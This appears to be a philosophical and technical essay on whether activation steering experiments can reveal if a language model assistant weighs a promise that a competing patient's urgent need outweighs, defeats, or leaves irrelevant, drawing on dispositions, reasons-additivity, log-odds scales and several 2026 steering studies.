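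Coherence, as a requirement on beliefs, applies only partly to values. A belief should survive rephrasing, and a regard for promises should respond to "gave her word" as it does to "promised". This standard is hard to meet. In earlier work, the same two philosophers tested probes meant to read beliefs from activations. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" were included. Coherence also requires beliefs to be logically consistent, but this part does not apply to values. It is a mistake to believe both that the slot is free and that it isn't, but anyone facing a hard choice has a reason to do something and a reason not to.

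Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein want this mainly so that a researcher can find the representation where the answers are known and use it where they are not. A single direction for promises, for example, should work for appointments, borrowed books and parcels. The evidence for uniformity is mixed even for beliefs. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction for truth differed between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities. Values might be less uniform still, since a model could give promises to patients much more weight than promises to suppliers. Such a model would hold a narrower value than the one the researcher had in mind.

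Use is the most important standard for the clinic's question. It requires the model to draw on the state, in a role appropriate to a belief, when it produces its answer. Herrmann and Levinstein test for this by intervening. If a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day, but recommends a newspaper after the researcher pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, this is evidence that it was using the belief. They admit that the test is difficult for beliefs because a belief's effect depends on the model's goals. Honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs, but behave very differently. Values are easier to test this way, because a regard for promises favours keeping them whatever the model's other goals. However, when a competing value outweighs the one being tested, removing the tested value should change the log-odds but not the answer.

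### Packed glasses and styrofoam dishes

Things often fail to do what they are disposed to do. The philosophers Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird gave the example of a fragile glass in protective packing, which would survive being struck. They argued that the glass is still fragile, but the packing masks its disposition to break. Their example is an objection to the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), which is that an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck.

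An outweighed promise is like the packed glass, which is fragile but protected by its packing. The assistant is disposed to keep its promises, but the urgent patient's need prevents it from doing so. If Mrs Novak's silence cancelled the promise, her case is more like that of a fragile glass that nobody has struck, because the assistant has no promise left to keep. An assistant with no regard for promises is like a steel cup, which isn't fragile at all.

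A mask may only partly suppress a disposition. Turyn gives the example of a lid on a cup of tea, which keeps in most of the heat. Bubble wrap may only make a glass less likely to break, or make it crack instead of shatter. Similarly, when a promise is outweighed, we should expect the assistant to give the slot away, but with less confidence than if it had promised nothing. Turyn also asks how to tell a masked disposition from one that was never there, and points out that it matters what we count as the object. A glass is fragile, but a parcel containing the glass and its bubble wrap is not. In the same way, a language model might value promises while the clinic's assistant, which consists of that model and a set of instructions, does not.

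Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen argue that the packed glass is disposed only to break when struck without packing, not to break when struck. By the same reasoning, the assistant would have only the more specific disposition to keep promises when nobody calls with something urgent. Turyn objects that specifying such a disposition would require excluding infinitely many possible masks, and that even a complete list would fail if the outcome were partly a matter of chance. A further, practical objection is that the clinic wants to know whether urgency outweighs the promise in its model or cancels it, and the more specific disposition fits both equally well.

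An object can also behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. In an example of Lewis's, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam is within earshot. If anyone strikes the dish, he will hear it and tear the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, though it isn't fragile. Philosophers say it mimics fragility. Lewis's answer was that fragile things break through "a certain direct and standard process", and the man's tearing the dish apart is not such a process. Choi would say that the dish really is disposed to break while the man is nearby.

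### Whether steering supplies the value

A researcher with a steering vector may be in the position of the man who hates styrofoam. The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. A researcher adds a "promise" vector, and the assistant becomes more likely to keep Mrs Novak's slot.
2. This shows that the assistant already gave promises weight only if the vector worked through the process by which promises affect its ordinary choices.
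3. A vector can make the same answer more likely through a process that ordinary text never sets off.
4. The change in the answer looks the same either way.

The change in the answer therefore doesn't show by itself that the assistant held the value. Premise 2 is Lewis's requirement that the process be direct and standard. Premise 4 is hard to deny, because log-odds measure only the output. Most of the relevant research concerns premise 3, that steering can work by an abnormal route.

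Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that this is possible with a network small enough to check by hand. Its activations have four numbers each, and it sorts inputs into classes A and B. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. The difference of means is therefore

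v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5)

One unit in the next layer computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. It outputs zero for all four natural activations. Adding v to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. An ordinary steering vector has thus changed the network's answer from B to A entirely through a unit that outputs zero on every natural input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway.

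*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) offers suggestive evidence from real language models. The researchers gave models prompts with scrambled examples, such as English words matched with the wrong Spanish translations, and used steering to restore the correct behaviour. The effective vector was 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations on scrambled and correct prompts in a Llama model, and 77 times as long in a Qwen model that put verbs into the past tense. The Llama vector achieved 82% of the effect of pasting in the last token's activations from the correct prompt at every remaining layer, and the Qwen vector achieved 54%. When the researchers shrank the vectors to the length of the typical difference, they achieved less than 2%.

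This looks like mimicry, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Pasting in the model's own activation from the correct prompt at only the steered layer also had almost no effect, so the relevant information may have been at other tokens or in later layers. The researchers picked one task and one layer per model where steering worked well, so the results don't show how common such large vectors are.

The same researchers showed a case in which a model clearly used an edited state. They trained a Qwen model to follow a position through a series of moves and write down each step. Then they changed the model's internal record of part of the current position without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the altered position in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When they changed the next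 move, the model's answer changed to match. An edit can therefore work through a model's normal process, and researchers can show this if they know what should follow from the edited state. It is much harder to say what should follow from a promise than from a move in a game.

### Small doses, ordinary states and changes in the text

One way to avoid mimicry is to keep the intervention small. If a model ignores promises, the difference between activations with a promise and activations without one should not affect its choice. So if a researcher moves an activation no further than that difference and the choice shifts, the model's later layers are sensitive to something that ordinary texts about promises also change. This argument is good but not conclusive, because a small intervention can also activate a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted artificial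 pathways in four language models and made sure that they stayed inactive on all the test prompts. In a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the genuine one. They suggest this may be because the planted pathway let small, typical-looking changes alter the decision, while the genuine pathway often needed larger ones.

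For the same reason, checking that steered activations resemble those the model reaches on ordinary prompts is useful but not sufficient. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports such a check for Google's model Gemma 3. Interventions kept the activations within about 10% of their original length and pointing in almost the same direction. They affected the model's stated confidence at one token but had a markedly different effect at the next, although they moved the activations about equally far from normal at both, so general disruption can't explain the result. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a way to stay even closer to ordinary states by moving activations along the curved surface on which natural ones lie instead of in a straight line.

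Liu and Chen estimated how often hidden pathways operate when nobody has planted them. They confined later neurons to the ranges they occupy in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision was lost. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside those ranges. This is reassuring about difference-of-means vectors, which were among the methods tested, but less so about vectors that a researcher optimises to produce a particular answer. When Liu and Chen optimised vectors this way in a Qwen model and ruled out the direction that normally worked, their check flagged about 30% of the successes on a grammar task. In tests with planted pathways, the check caught 80% to 94% of the successes that used neurons outside their usual ranges, but at most 2.6% of those in which each neuron stayed within its range and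 only the combination was unusual.

The strongest reply to the objection is to compare steering with changes to the text. Adding the promise vector should affect the assistant's choice roughly as adding a promise to the prompt does, and subtracting it should act like removing the promise. If the vector has a strong effect but no promise in any text does, the vector has supplied the value. Researchers need to compare many cases, because Grant and colleagues also describe edits that seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another. The comparison makes steering depend on the text variants it was supposed to improve on. But a rewritten prompt and a steering vector probably have different side effects, so a result that both produce is more credible than a result from either alone.

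### How models respond to being pushed off course

Recent work suggests that models partly correct for unusual activations. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, took activations from ordinary text in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, rotated them by various angles, and observed how the following layers changed them. Each natural activation lay in a region, which they call a basin, where the layers pushed neighbouring activations apart relatively little. Between two natural activations there was usually a barrier, where the layers pushed activations apart much more. Artificial activations with the same average and spread as natural ones generally had no barrier between them. As these artificial activations passed through more layers, they came to grow in length at about the same rate as natural ones, which the researchers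 interpret as error correction.

If this is right, a small dose may leave an activation in its original basin, where later layers largely undo the push. A model that doesn't respond to a small dose might therefore still give weight to promises. The choice might also change abruptly when a larger dose pushes the activation across a barrier. Finlayson and colleagues used this idea to improve steering from English to Chinese, choosing each dose so that the activation landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. On a varied sample of web text, 78% of tokens were Chinese, compared with 75% with the best fixed dose.

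Error correction might also weaken the objection that steering supplies the value. Even if a vector pushes an activation somewhere unusual, later layers might return it to a state that ordinary text produces and continue normally. Shih and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiments. When they subtracted the vector soon after adding it, its specific effect disappeared, so the push had apparently not become a lasting state of the model's own.

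Steering can also put a model into a state it normally enters for a reason, even when that reason is absent. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for refusing requests and another for complying with them. The model's activations lay in the refusal basin when it refused to explain how to poison someone. It readily explained why the sky is blue, but refused once the researchers moved the activation at the first token of its reply into the refusal basin. The steering used the model's existing disposition to refuse harmful requests. But it didn't show that the model had seen some danger in explaining the colour of the sky and decided that other considerations outweighed it. Similarly, if a promise vector gets the assistant to keep Mrs Novak's slot, the assistant may well value promises, but its promise to her may still have had no weight in its decision to give the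 slot away.

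## What each explanation predicts when the model is steered

To find out whether the promise to Mrs Novak had any weight in the assistant's decision, a researcher needs an experiment whose result depends on why the assistant gave the slot to the urgent patient. A simple formula helps identify such experiments.

### A formula for the appointment

Let L be the log-odds of keeping the promise rather than giving the slot away:

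L = b + w·r·g − v·c

The default b is the value of L when there is no promise and no urgent need. The variable r is 1 when the prompt contains the promise and 0 when it doesn't, w is the weight the model gives to promises, and g is 1 if the promise is in force and 0 if something has defeated it. The rival consideration is the other patient's urgent need, which has weight v and is present when c is 1 and absent when c is 0.

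The formula and its numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has shown that a language model allocates appointments this way. But they are enough to reproduce the clinic's problem. With both the promise and the urgent patient present:

- If the promise is outweighed, b = 0, w = 2, g = 1 and v = 5, so L = 2 − 5 = −3.
- If the promise is defeated, b = 0, w = 2, g = 0 and v = 3, so L = 0 − 3 = −3.
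- If promises are absent from the model's choices, b = 0, w = 0 and v = 3, so L = 0 − 3 = −3.

In all three models, the assistant has a 4.7% chance of keeping the promise. The urgent need must have a weight of 5 in the model that gives weight to the promise, because it has to outweigh the promise, but only 3 in the other two. The clinic can't see this difference in its records.

Each intervention changes one term of the formula. The table gives the resulting log-odds and, in brackets, the chance that the model keeps the promise.

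| Intervention | Promise outweighed | Promise defeated | Promise absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 (4.7%) | −3 (4.7%) | −3 (4.7%) |
| Triple the promise (r = 3) | +1 (73%) | −3 (4.7%) | −3 (4.7%) |
| Remove the rival (c = 0) | +2 (88%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| Remove the defeater (g = 1) | −3 (4.7%) | −1 (27%) | −3 (4.7%) |
| Ablate the promise (r = 0) | −5 (0.7%) | −3 (4.7%) | −3 (4.7%) |
| Answer-level effect of +4 | +1 (73%) | +1 (73%) | +1 (73%) |

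Adding a promise vector at a suitable strength might triple r. This affects only the model that weighs the promise, because the other two give the promise zero weight. Removing the competing consideration also distinguishes that model from the other two, but it leaves both of those at an even choice, so it can't show whether the promise was defeated or promises never mattered.

To separate those two, the researcher has to remove the defeater, for example by patching in an activation from a run in which Mrs Novak confirmed her appointment. The model that had cancelled the promise then moves from −3 to −1. It still gives the slot away almost three times in four, because a promise of weight 2 doesn't outweigh a need of weight 3. A researcher who recorded only the more likely answer would see no change.

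Ablating the promise is the most direct test of whether it had any weight in the decision, but also the easiest to misread. In the model that weighs the promise, ablation lowers the log-odds of keeping the slot by two units, which is the most the promise ever contributes, but the probability only drops from 4.7% to 0.7%. If the researcher samples 100 replies under each condition, she can expect the assistant to keep the slot about five times with the promise and about once without it. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size, so she should calculate the log-odds from the model's own probabilities rather than count replies.

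### Why a rising dose curve is not enough

The last row of the table is the most troublesome. A vector that directly favours the answer "keep the slot" by four units moves all three models to 73%. Tripling the promise also moves the model that weighs it to 73%.

Trying more doses doesn't help. Suppose a dose d adds d to the presence of the promise and also adds k·d directly to the log-odds. Then

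L = b + w·(r + d)·g − v·c + k·d

and each unit of dose raises L by w·g + k. In the model that weighs the promise, with no answer-level effect, this is 2 + 0. In a model that ignores promises, with an answer-level effect of 2 per unit, it is 0 + 2. Both models follow the line −3 + 2d at every dose. A smooth curve that rises with the dose therefore shows that the vector does something, but not that the model gives promises weight.

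Comparing situations is more informative than comparing doses. In the model that cancels unconfirmed promises, each unit of dose adds k when Mrs Novak hasn't confirmed and w + k when she has. Subtracting the first amount from the second removes k, the answer-level effect, and leaves w. This works only if k is the same in both situations and effects add on the scale the researcher uses.

### Models that resemble one with an outweighed promise

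The clinic's first idea was to check what the model does when the next caller has no urgent need. A model can pass this test without giving promises any weight. Suppose training has given a model a tendency to keep existing bookings, with b = 2, w = 0 and v = 5. It gives the slot to the urgent patient because 2 − 5 = −3, and it keeps the booking when there is no urgent patient because the total is then +2. The model that weighs the promise gives the same two results.

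The two models give different results if the researcher removes both the promise and the urgent patient. The model that weighs promises then falls to its default of 0, while the one that leaves bookings alone stays at +2. Ablating only the promise would also separate them in principle, since the first model would move from −3 to −5 and the second would stay at −3. But that two-unit change lowers the chance of keeping the slot only from 4.7% to 0.7%, whereas with the urgent patient gone it lowers the chance from 88% to 50%.

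This comparison can also fail to distinguish the two explanations. Under the clinic rule that an urgent call cancels existing bookings, the rival is also the defeater, so g is 0 whenever c is 1. With b = 0, w = 2 and v = 3, a model that follows the rule matches a model that weighs the promise, both when only the rival disappears and when the promise and the rival disappear together.

| Intervention | Promise outweighed | Bookings stand by default | Urgent calls cancel bookings |
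|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Remove the rival | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Remove the rival and the promise | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Triple the promise, rival present | +1 | −3 | −3 |

Tripling the strength of the promise vector while the urgent patient is still on the line distinguishes the explanations, provided that the vector doesn't directly push the model toward an answer. So no single intervention is a reliable sign that the promise was outweighed. Removing the urgent patient shows whether the promise can ever make a difference, and strengthening or ablating the promise while the patient is still there shows whether it made a difference in this decision.

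Attenuated promises fall in between. If a remark from Mrs Novak that she could easily come tomorrow halves the promise, then g is 0.5, and with a rival of weight 4 the log-odds are again 1 − 4 = −3. Tripling the promise raises them to −1, and deleting her remark raises them to −2, so this model responds both to a stronger promise and to the removal of whatever weakens it. Tripling the promise has less effect as g gets smaller. At 0.05 it adds only 0.2 units, so a researcher can show that a promise counted for very little but can hardly show that it counted for nothing.

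### Whether considerations add up

The formula adds the promise and subtracts the rival. Many philosophers doubt that reasons combine so simply, and the best-known argument they criticize is James Rachels's about killing and letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought that Jones behaves just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

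Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to drawing a general conclusion from one pair of cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, this inference assumes that any factor that matters at all makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. According to Kagan, this in turn assumes that the status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. He asked why the factors should add rather than multiply, or combine in some other way. Somebody could also describe an equally well-matched pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die. If one pair were enough to settle the question, the two pairs together would prove a contradiction.

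A steering experiment can easily repeat Rachels's mistake. A researcher might ablate the promise in Mrs Novak's case, find no change and conclude that the model gives promises no weight. That conclusion is false for the model that cancels unconfirmed promises, because w is 2 and the researcher happened to pick a case in which g is 0. The null result is good evidence only about Mrs Novak's promise.

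Warren Quinn argued that killing is harder to justify than letting die, although an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die may be equally bad. He compares the right to keep the police out of one's home with the right to keep out other citizens. It takes less to override the right against the police, yet an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad. How much it takes to override a consideration therefore measures its strength, and this can differ greatly between two cases that end in the same verdict. In the clinic case, an experimenter would make the second patient's need gradually more urgent, with and without a promise, and record how urgent it must be before the assistant gives up the slot.

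Kagan's objection is not serious here, because the formula multiplies as well as adds, so g can cancel the promise before the addition. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, defends this way of weighing reasons. Reasons go on the scale only after the context has fixed how much each one weighs, and a disabler such as coercion can set a reason's weight to zero. Tucker points out that this is consistent with the scale metaphor, since even a physical object weighs less in space than on Earth.

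Tucker applies the same idea to reasons that seem not to add. If an act would benefit only Bert, or only Ernie, the benefit might weigh 10. If it would benefit both, the total might be 18 rather than 20 because each further benefit counts for a little less. Tucker replies that each benefit attenuates the other, so each weighs 9 and the two still add up to 18. He gives a different answer to a case from John Horty. Heat and rain are each reasons not to go for a run, but together they make a weaker reason because rain makes the heat more bearable. Tucker answers that the basic reason is how miserable the run would be, and that heat and rain matter only because they affect it.

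These replies are reasonable, but they allow new weights to be chosen for each context, and almost any total can then be written as a sum. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, reaches a similar conclusion more formally. He argues that additivity, properly defined, places almost no constraint on how good whole outcomes are, because we can nearly always assign the parts values that add up to the right totals. If only the wholes can exist on their own, so that only their values matter in practice, then it makes little difference whether value is additive.

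The formula therefore says something testable only because it uses the same w in different situations. For example, it implies that when the promise is in force it adds as much with the urgent patient as without her. A researcher can check this with four versions of the prompt:

L(promise, rival) − L(rival only) = L(promise only) − L(neither)

For the model that weighs the promise, the left side is −3 − (−5) = 2 and the right side is 2 − 0 = 2. Under the rule that urgent calls cancel bookings, the left side is −3 − (−3) = 0 and the right side is still 2. A mismatch shows that one fixed weight can't explain the results, but it doesn't show on its own whether the competing consideration cancels the promise, weakens it or affects it in some other way.

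Even a good match at a few points is limited evidence. Lechler discusses a rule that adds the strengths of two reasons, except that the total is 500 lower when the first reason has a strength of exactly 10. Training is unlikely to produce that particular rule, but a language model could well have other exceptions, such as treating promises to children differently, that a handful of prompts and doses would miss.

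### Overlapping considerations and the default

Adding can also fail when the researcher counts something twice. In Brown's extreme example, if the value of two facts together were always the sum of their separate values, a fact combined with itself would be worth twice as much as the fact alone. But the combination is just the same fact, so its value would have to equal twice itself, which is possible only if it is zero. Brown therefore thinks that Kagan's complaint applies to a naive kind of additivity that ignores overlap. Tucker gives two reasons not to shoot someone, that it would cause pain and that it would cause severe pain. Adding them in full would count some of the pain twice.

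The vectors in a steering experiment can overlap in a similar way. A vector for "the assistant promised her the slot" and one for "she expects to have the slot" probably overlap a good deal, since people usually expect what they have been promised. If each adds two units on its own, the two together might add only three. This might happen because both vectors act on the same consideration, so it wouldn't show that the promise carried less weight.

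Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, raises a problem unrelated to overlap. He scores each factor as 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, multiplies the score by the factor's weight and adds the results. An act is permissible if the total is high enough. Suppose an act is permissible whenever at least one of two factors is present. When only the first is present, the total is w₁ − w₂, and when only the second is present, it is w₂ − w₁. One total is the negative of the other, so both can be high enough only if both are zero and zero counts as high enough. But then the additive model can't represent an act that is permissible only when both factors are present, because that requires both totals to be too low. If zero doesn't count as high enough, the additive model can represent the second kind of act but not the first.

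Keeling argues that no plausible modification of the model avoids this. But to describe a language model, it is enough to add a default. If both weights are 1, a default of +1 gives "at least one" and a default of −1 gives "both". A philosopher who added a default would have to explain why morality should favor one side before any reasons come in, and why the default should differ between cases. A language model's defaults are facts about it that a researcher can measure by leaving out both the promise and the rival. Skipping that measurement can lead to mistakes, as in the example of the model that leaves bookings alone.

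Philosophers also disagree about whether weights are numbers. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, describes a man who lists the pros and cons of two flats and judges how heavily each counts, without needing to assign numbers or add anything up. Classical utilitarians do both, since for them each reason weighs as much as the pleasure or pain it concerns. With a language model, anyone with access to its probabilities can calculate the outcome as a number, but the researcher has to work back to the weights, which are differences between totals. An earlier paper by Brown, *The Composition of Reasons* (2013), argues for starting from the total in ethics too. It holds that several reasons combine into one larger reason with a weight of its own, and that this weight is more fundamental than the weights of its smallest parts.

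### Effects that depend on the scale

Whether two considerations add depends partly on the units. Here are the four versions of the prompt again, for the model that weighs the promise:

| Situation | Log-odds without the promise | Log-odds with the promise | Change in log-odds | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patient calls | −5 | −3 | +2 | 0.7% to 4.7% |
| No urgent patient | 0 | +2 | +2 | 50% to 88% |

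The model's formula gives the promise the same weight in both situations, so the promise shifts the log-odds by two units in each. That shift changes the probability by 38 percentage points without the urgent patient and only four with her. Someone who plotted the probabilities might well mistakenly report that urgency suppresses most of the promise's influence, which would sound like attenuation or even defeat.

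An effect can also be the same size in probabilities but differ in log-odds. Suppose a promise raises the chance of keeping the slot from 50% to 60% when nobody else needs it, and from 2% to 12% when somebody does. The effect is ten percentage points each time. In log-odds it is 0.4 when nobody else needs the slot and 1.9 when somebody does, so the promise seems to carry more than four times as much weight in the second case. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another, and in both examples, whether there is an interaction depends on the scale.

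Kagan's question about addition and multiplication is partly about scale, because effects that add in log-odds multiply in odds. The odds of keeping the slot are the probability of keeping it divided by the probability of not keeping it, and adding two units to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The promise therefore multiplies the odds by 7.4 and the urgent need divides them by about 148, which leaves odds of about 1 to 20.

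Some results don't depend on the scale. For a single prompt, a promise that leaves the log-odds unchanged also leaves the probability unchanged, and a promise that raises one can't lower the other. Brown notes something similar about value. Moving the zero point makes a sum of values incorrect, but any rescaling that preserves the order of the values also preserves which whole is better. Complete defeat and reversal are therefore safer conclusions than attenuation, because they depend only on whether the promise has an effect and in which direction, not on the size of the effect.

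When results are averaged over several prompts, probability and log-odds can move in opposite directions. If steering raises the probability on one prompt from 50% to 60% and lowers it on another from 2% to 1%, the average probability rises by 4.5 points, but the average log-odds fall slightly. If researchers report only one of these averages, the direction of the effect may depend on which scale they chose.

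Log-odds are still the better choice for the clinic's question because they match the last step of the model's computation. But considerations may not add in log-odds in earlier layers, so a researcher has to test whether they do.

### Steering as a change in prior belief

There is some direct evidence that steering does add in log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a language model as if it estimated how likely a concept is, such as a particular persona that it might adopt. Bayes's theorem says that the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence are its prior log-odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence. The researchers propose that examples in the prompt act as evidence for the persona, while steering changes the prior. This gives

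log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where m is the dose, a is the effect of one unit of dose, b is the model's prior leaning and N is the number of examples. The numbers γ and α describe how fast the evidence accumulates, with each further example adding less than the one before.

To test this, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B statements from five sets and asked whether it would say them. Each set was written to identify a persona, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers, and the researchers steered the model at 33 doses. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that only favoured "Yes" would not have produced the persona.

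The formula predicted the results at doses not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98. The correlations were about as high for a Qwen model, a Gemma model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes to make the persona's answer the more likely one. Suppose, for example, that b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the evidence term has to reach 6, which takes 36 examples. A dose that adds two units lowers the requirement to 4, which takes 16.

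The account also explains why steered models can appear to switch abruptly. In the clinic's formula, each extra unit of promise adds two units to the log-odds of keeping the slot, which raises the probability from 4.7% to 27%, then to 73% and then to 95%. The middle step is the largest only because a fixed change in log-odds moves a probability most when it is near 50%, though it may look as if the promise had suddenly come into force.

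In this account, the steering term a·m doesn't depend on the prompt. This matters for the clinic because it gives the term the same form as the answer-level effect in the first table. If promise vectors always worked this way, steering would shift every model by the same amount in every situation, and we couldn't tell from the slopes whether the promise had been defeated.

Bigelow and colleagues didn't test anything that strong. All the examples in their prompts supported the persona, and none gave the model a reason to disregard it, so the experiment contained nothing like g. The model that weighs promises would also respond to steering by a constant amount as long as the promise stayed in force. The researchers also fitted their formula to averages over many prompts, which can hide large differences between individual cases. Their results are good evidence for measuring steering in log-odds,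 but they don't show whether a defeater can block a vector's effect.

The fit also breaks down at large doses. Beyond a limit that varied between personas, the effect of steering faded and the model's answers drifted towards 50%, even after many examples. This could be very misleading in the clinic's case, because the assistant starts with only a 4.7% chance of keeping the slot. A dose that merely disrupts the assistant would raise that chance towards 50%, whether or not it values promises. A negative dose can test for this. If the vector works through the promise, reversing its sign should make the assistant even less likely to keep the slot, whereas disruption would still raise the chance towards 50%.

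The account predicts a constant shift because the researchers assume that the model reads its belief in a concept from an activation by taking a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Adding a fixed vector to the activation then changes the sum by a fixed amount, whatever the activation was. But cancelling a promise multiplies it by zero. When the promise is defeated, a vector added before this step should therefore have no effect, while one added after it should have its full effect.

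The choice of vector and layer therefore matters. Suppose the vector represents a promise still in force, or the researcher adds it in a layer after the model has already taken Mrs Novak's silence into account. The vector then adds two units to the product r·g rather than to r alone. The model that weighs the promise still goes to 2 × (1 + 2) − 5 = +1, but the model that cancelled the promise now also goes to 2 × (0 + 2) − 3 = +1. Only the model that ignores promises stays at −3. A researcher who expected the results in the first table would wrongly conclude that the promise had been outweighed in both of the models that reached +1. She could avoid this by first checking that the vector has less effect when the model clearly treats a promise as cancelled, such as when the patient herself has released the clinic from it.

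## What a steering vector changes

Testing a vector on cancelled promises is useful only if the vector is related to promises. Researchers name a vector after the examples they build it from and usually compare it with random vectors of the same length. If a "promise" vector makes the assistant more likely to keep Mrs Novak's slot and random vectors don't, the vector's direction matters. But a vector that made the assistant more cautious, or more inclined to follow rules of any kind, would produce the same result. Several studies from 2026 used controls that can distinguish these possibilities, and the vectors often changed something broader or more superficial than their names suggest.

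### Comparing a vector with its competitor

In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one vector for Kantian deontology and another for act utilitarianism. For a Kantian, whether an act is right depends on the principle behind it. For an act utilitarian, it depends on how much welfare results. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both object to deceiving a friend, the Kantian because deception treats the friend merely as a means, and the utilitarian because it reduces total welfare. A vector that controls Kantian reasoning should therefore change the reasons a model gives, even when its decision stays the same.

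The experiment used the open models Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model read moral dilemmas with a neutral instruction to give a decision and its reasons, and again with an instruction that defined one of the theories and told the model to apply it. Xu and Sun averaged the difference in layer 20 activations between the two instructions to get one vector per theory. Two other methods gave nearly the same directions. They then steered the models on new dilemmas. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every reply for both theories on whether it used the theory's standard, applied that standard to the situation and supported the conclusion with it. Each criterion was worth up to two points, and dividing the total by six gave a score between 0 and 1.

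Suppose unsteered replies have an average Kantian score of 0.50 and the Kantian vector raises it to 0.62. That looks like a success, unless the utilitarian vector raises the Kantian score to 0.60. The competing-target test measures the remaining difference, which Xu and Sun call specificity:

Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

Spec(U) = Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)

Y_K and Y_U are the Kantian and utilitarian scores, and v_K and v_U are the Kantian and utilitarian vectors. The test averages the two specificities because one vector may be stronger than the other. If the Kantian vector raises both scores by 0.2 and the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.1, the specificities are 0.1 and −0.1. Their average is zero, which is correct because neither vector raises its own score more than the other score.

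A small difference might only mean that the experiment was too small to detect a larger one. Xu and Sun therefore used an equivalence test to check whether they could rule out a difference big enough to matter, which they set at 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point on the six-point scale. They used prompting as a positive control, because a null result for the vectors would be uninformative if the scores couldn't separate replies to a Kantian instruction from replies to a utilitarian one.

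Prompting separated the theories almost completely, and the vectors hardly separated them at all. These are the results for difference-of-means vectors at the larger of two doses, over all 32 held-out situations:

| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average specificity of the two instructions | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Average specificity of the two vectors | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Upper 95% bound for the vectors | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
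| Pairs of vectors that gave identical replies | 5% | 8% | 33% |

The identical replies are especially convincing because they don't depend on scoring. At half the dose, on the first eight situations, the two vectors produced the same reply word for word in 20% of cases in Llama, 19% in OLMo and 59% in Qwen. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these replies differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the reply in the same way. In Qwen, most of them matched the unsteered reply, so neither vector had changed it.

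One dilemma concerned a teacher who suspects a student of cheating. OLMo's unsteered reply scored 0.83 for both theories. An instruction to reason as a Kantian changed the scores to 1.00 and 0, but steering with either vector left both at 0.83.

### Fat-handed interventions

Philosophers of science call an intervention fat-handed if it changes its target together with something else that also affects the outcome, like a thick finger that presses two keys at once. The Kantian vector is a good example because an instruction to apply Kant's theory differs from a neutral instruction both in requiring an ethical theory and in specifying which one. The vector combines both differences, so it can make a reply more Kantian just by making it more theoretical.

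The two vectors can be split into a shared part s and a specific part d:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

If the vectors have equal length and c is the cosine of the angle between them, the squared length of d is a fraction (1 − c)/2 of theirs. The average cosine was 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo, so the part specific to a theory made up only 5 to 8% of the squared length. The shared part resembled the effect of asking for an unnamed ethical framework more than the effect of adding a non-moral paragraph of similar length. Vectors for an economic and a legal perspective also had a large shared part, and its cosine with the ethical shared part was about 0.7. The shared part therefore seems to come mostly from the request to adopt some framework.

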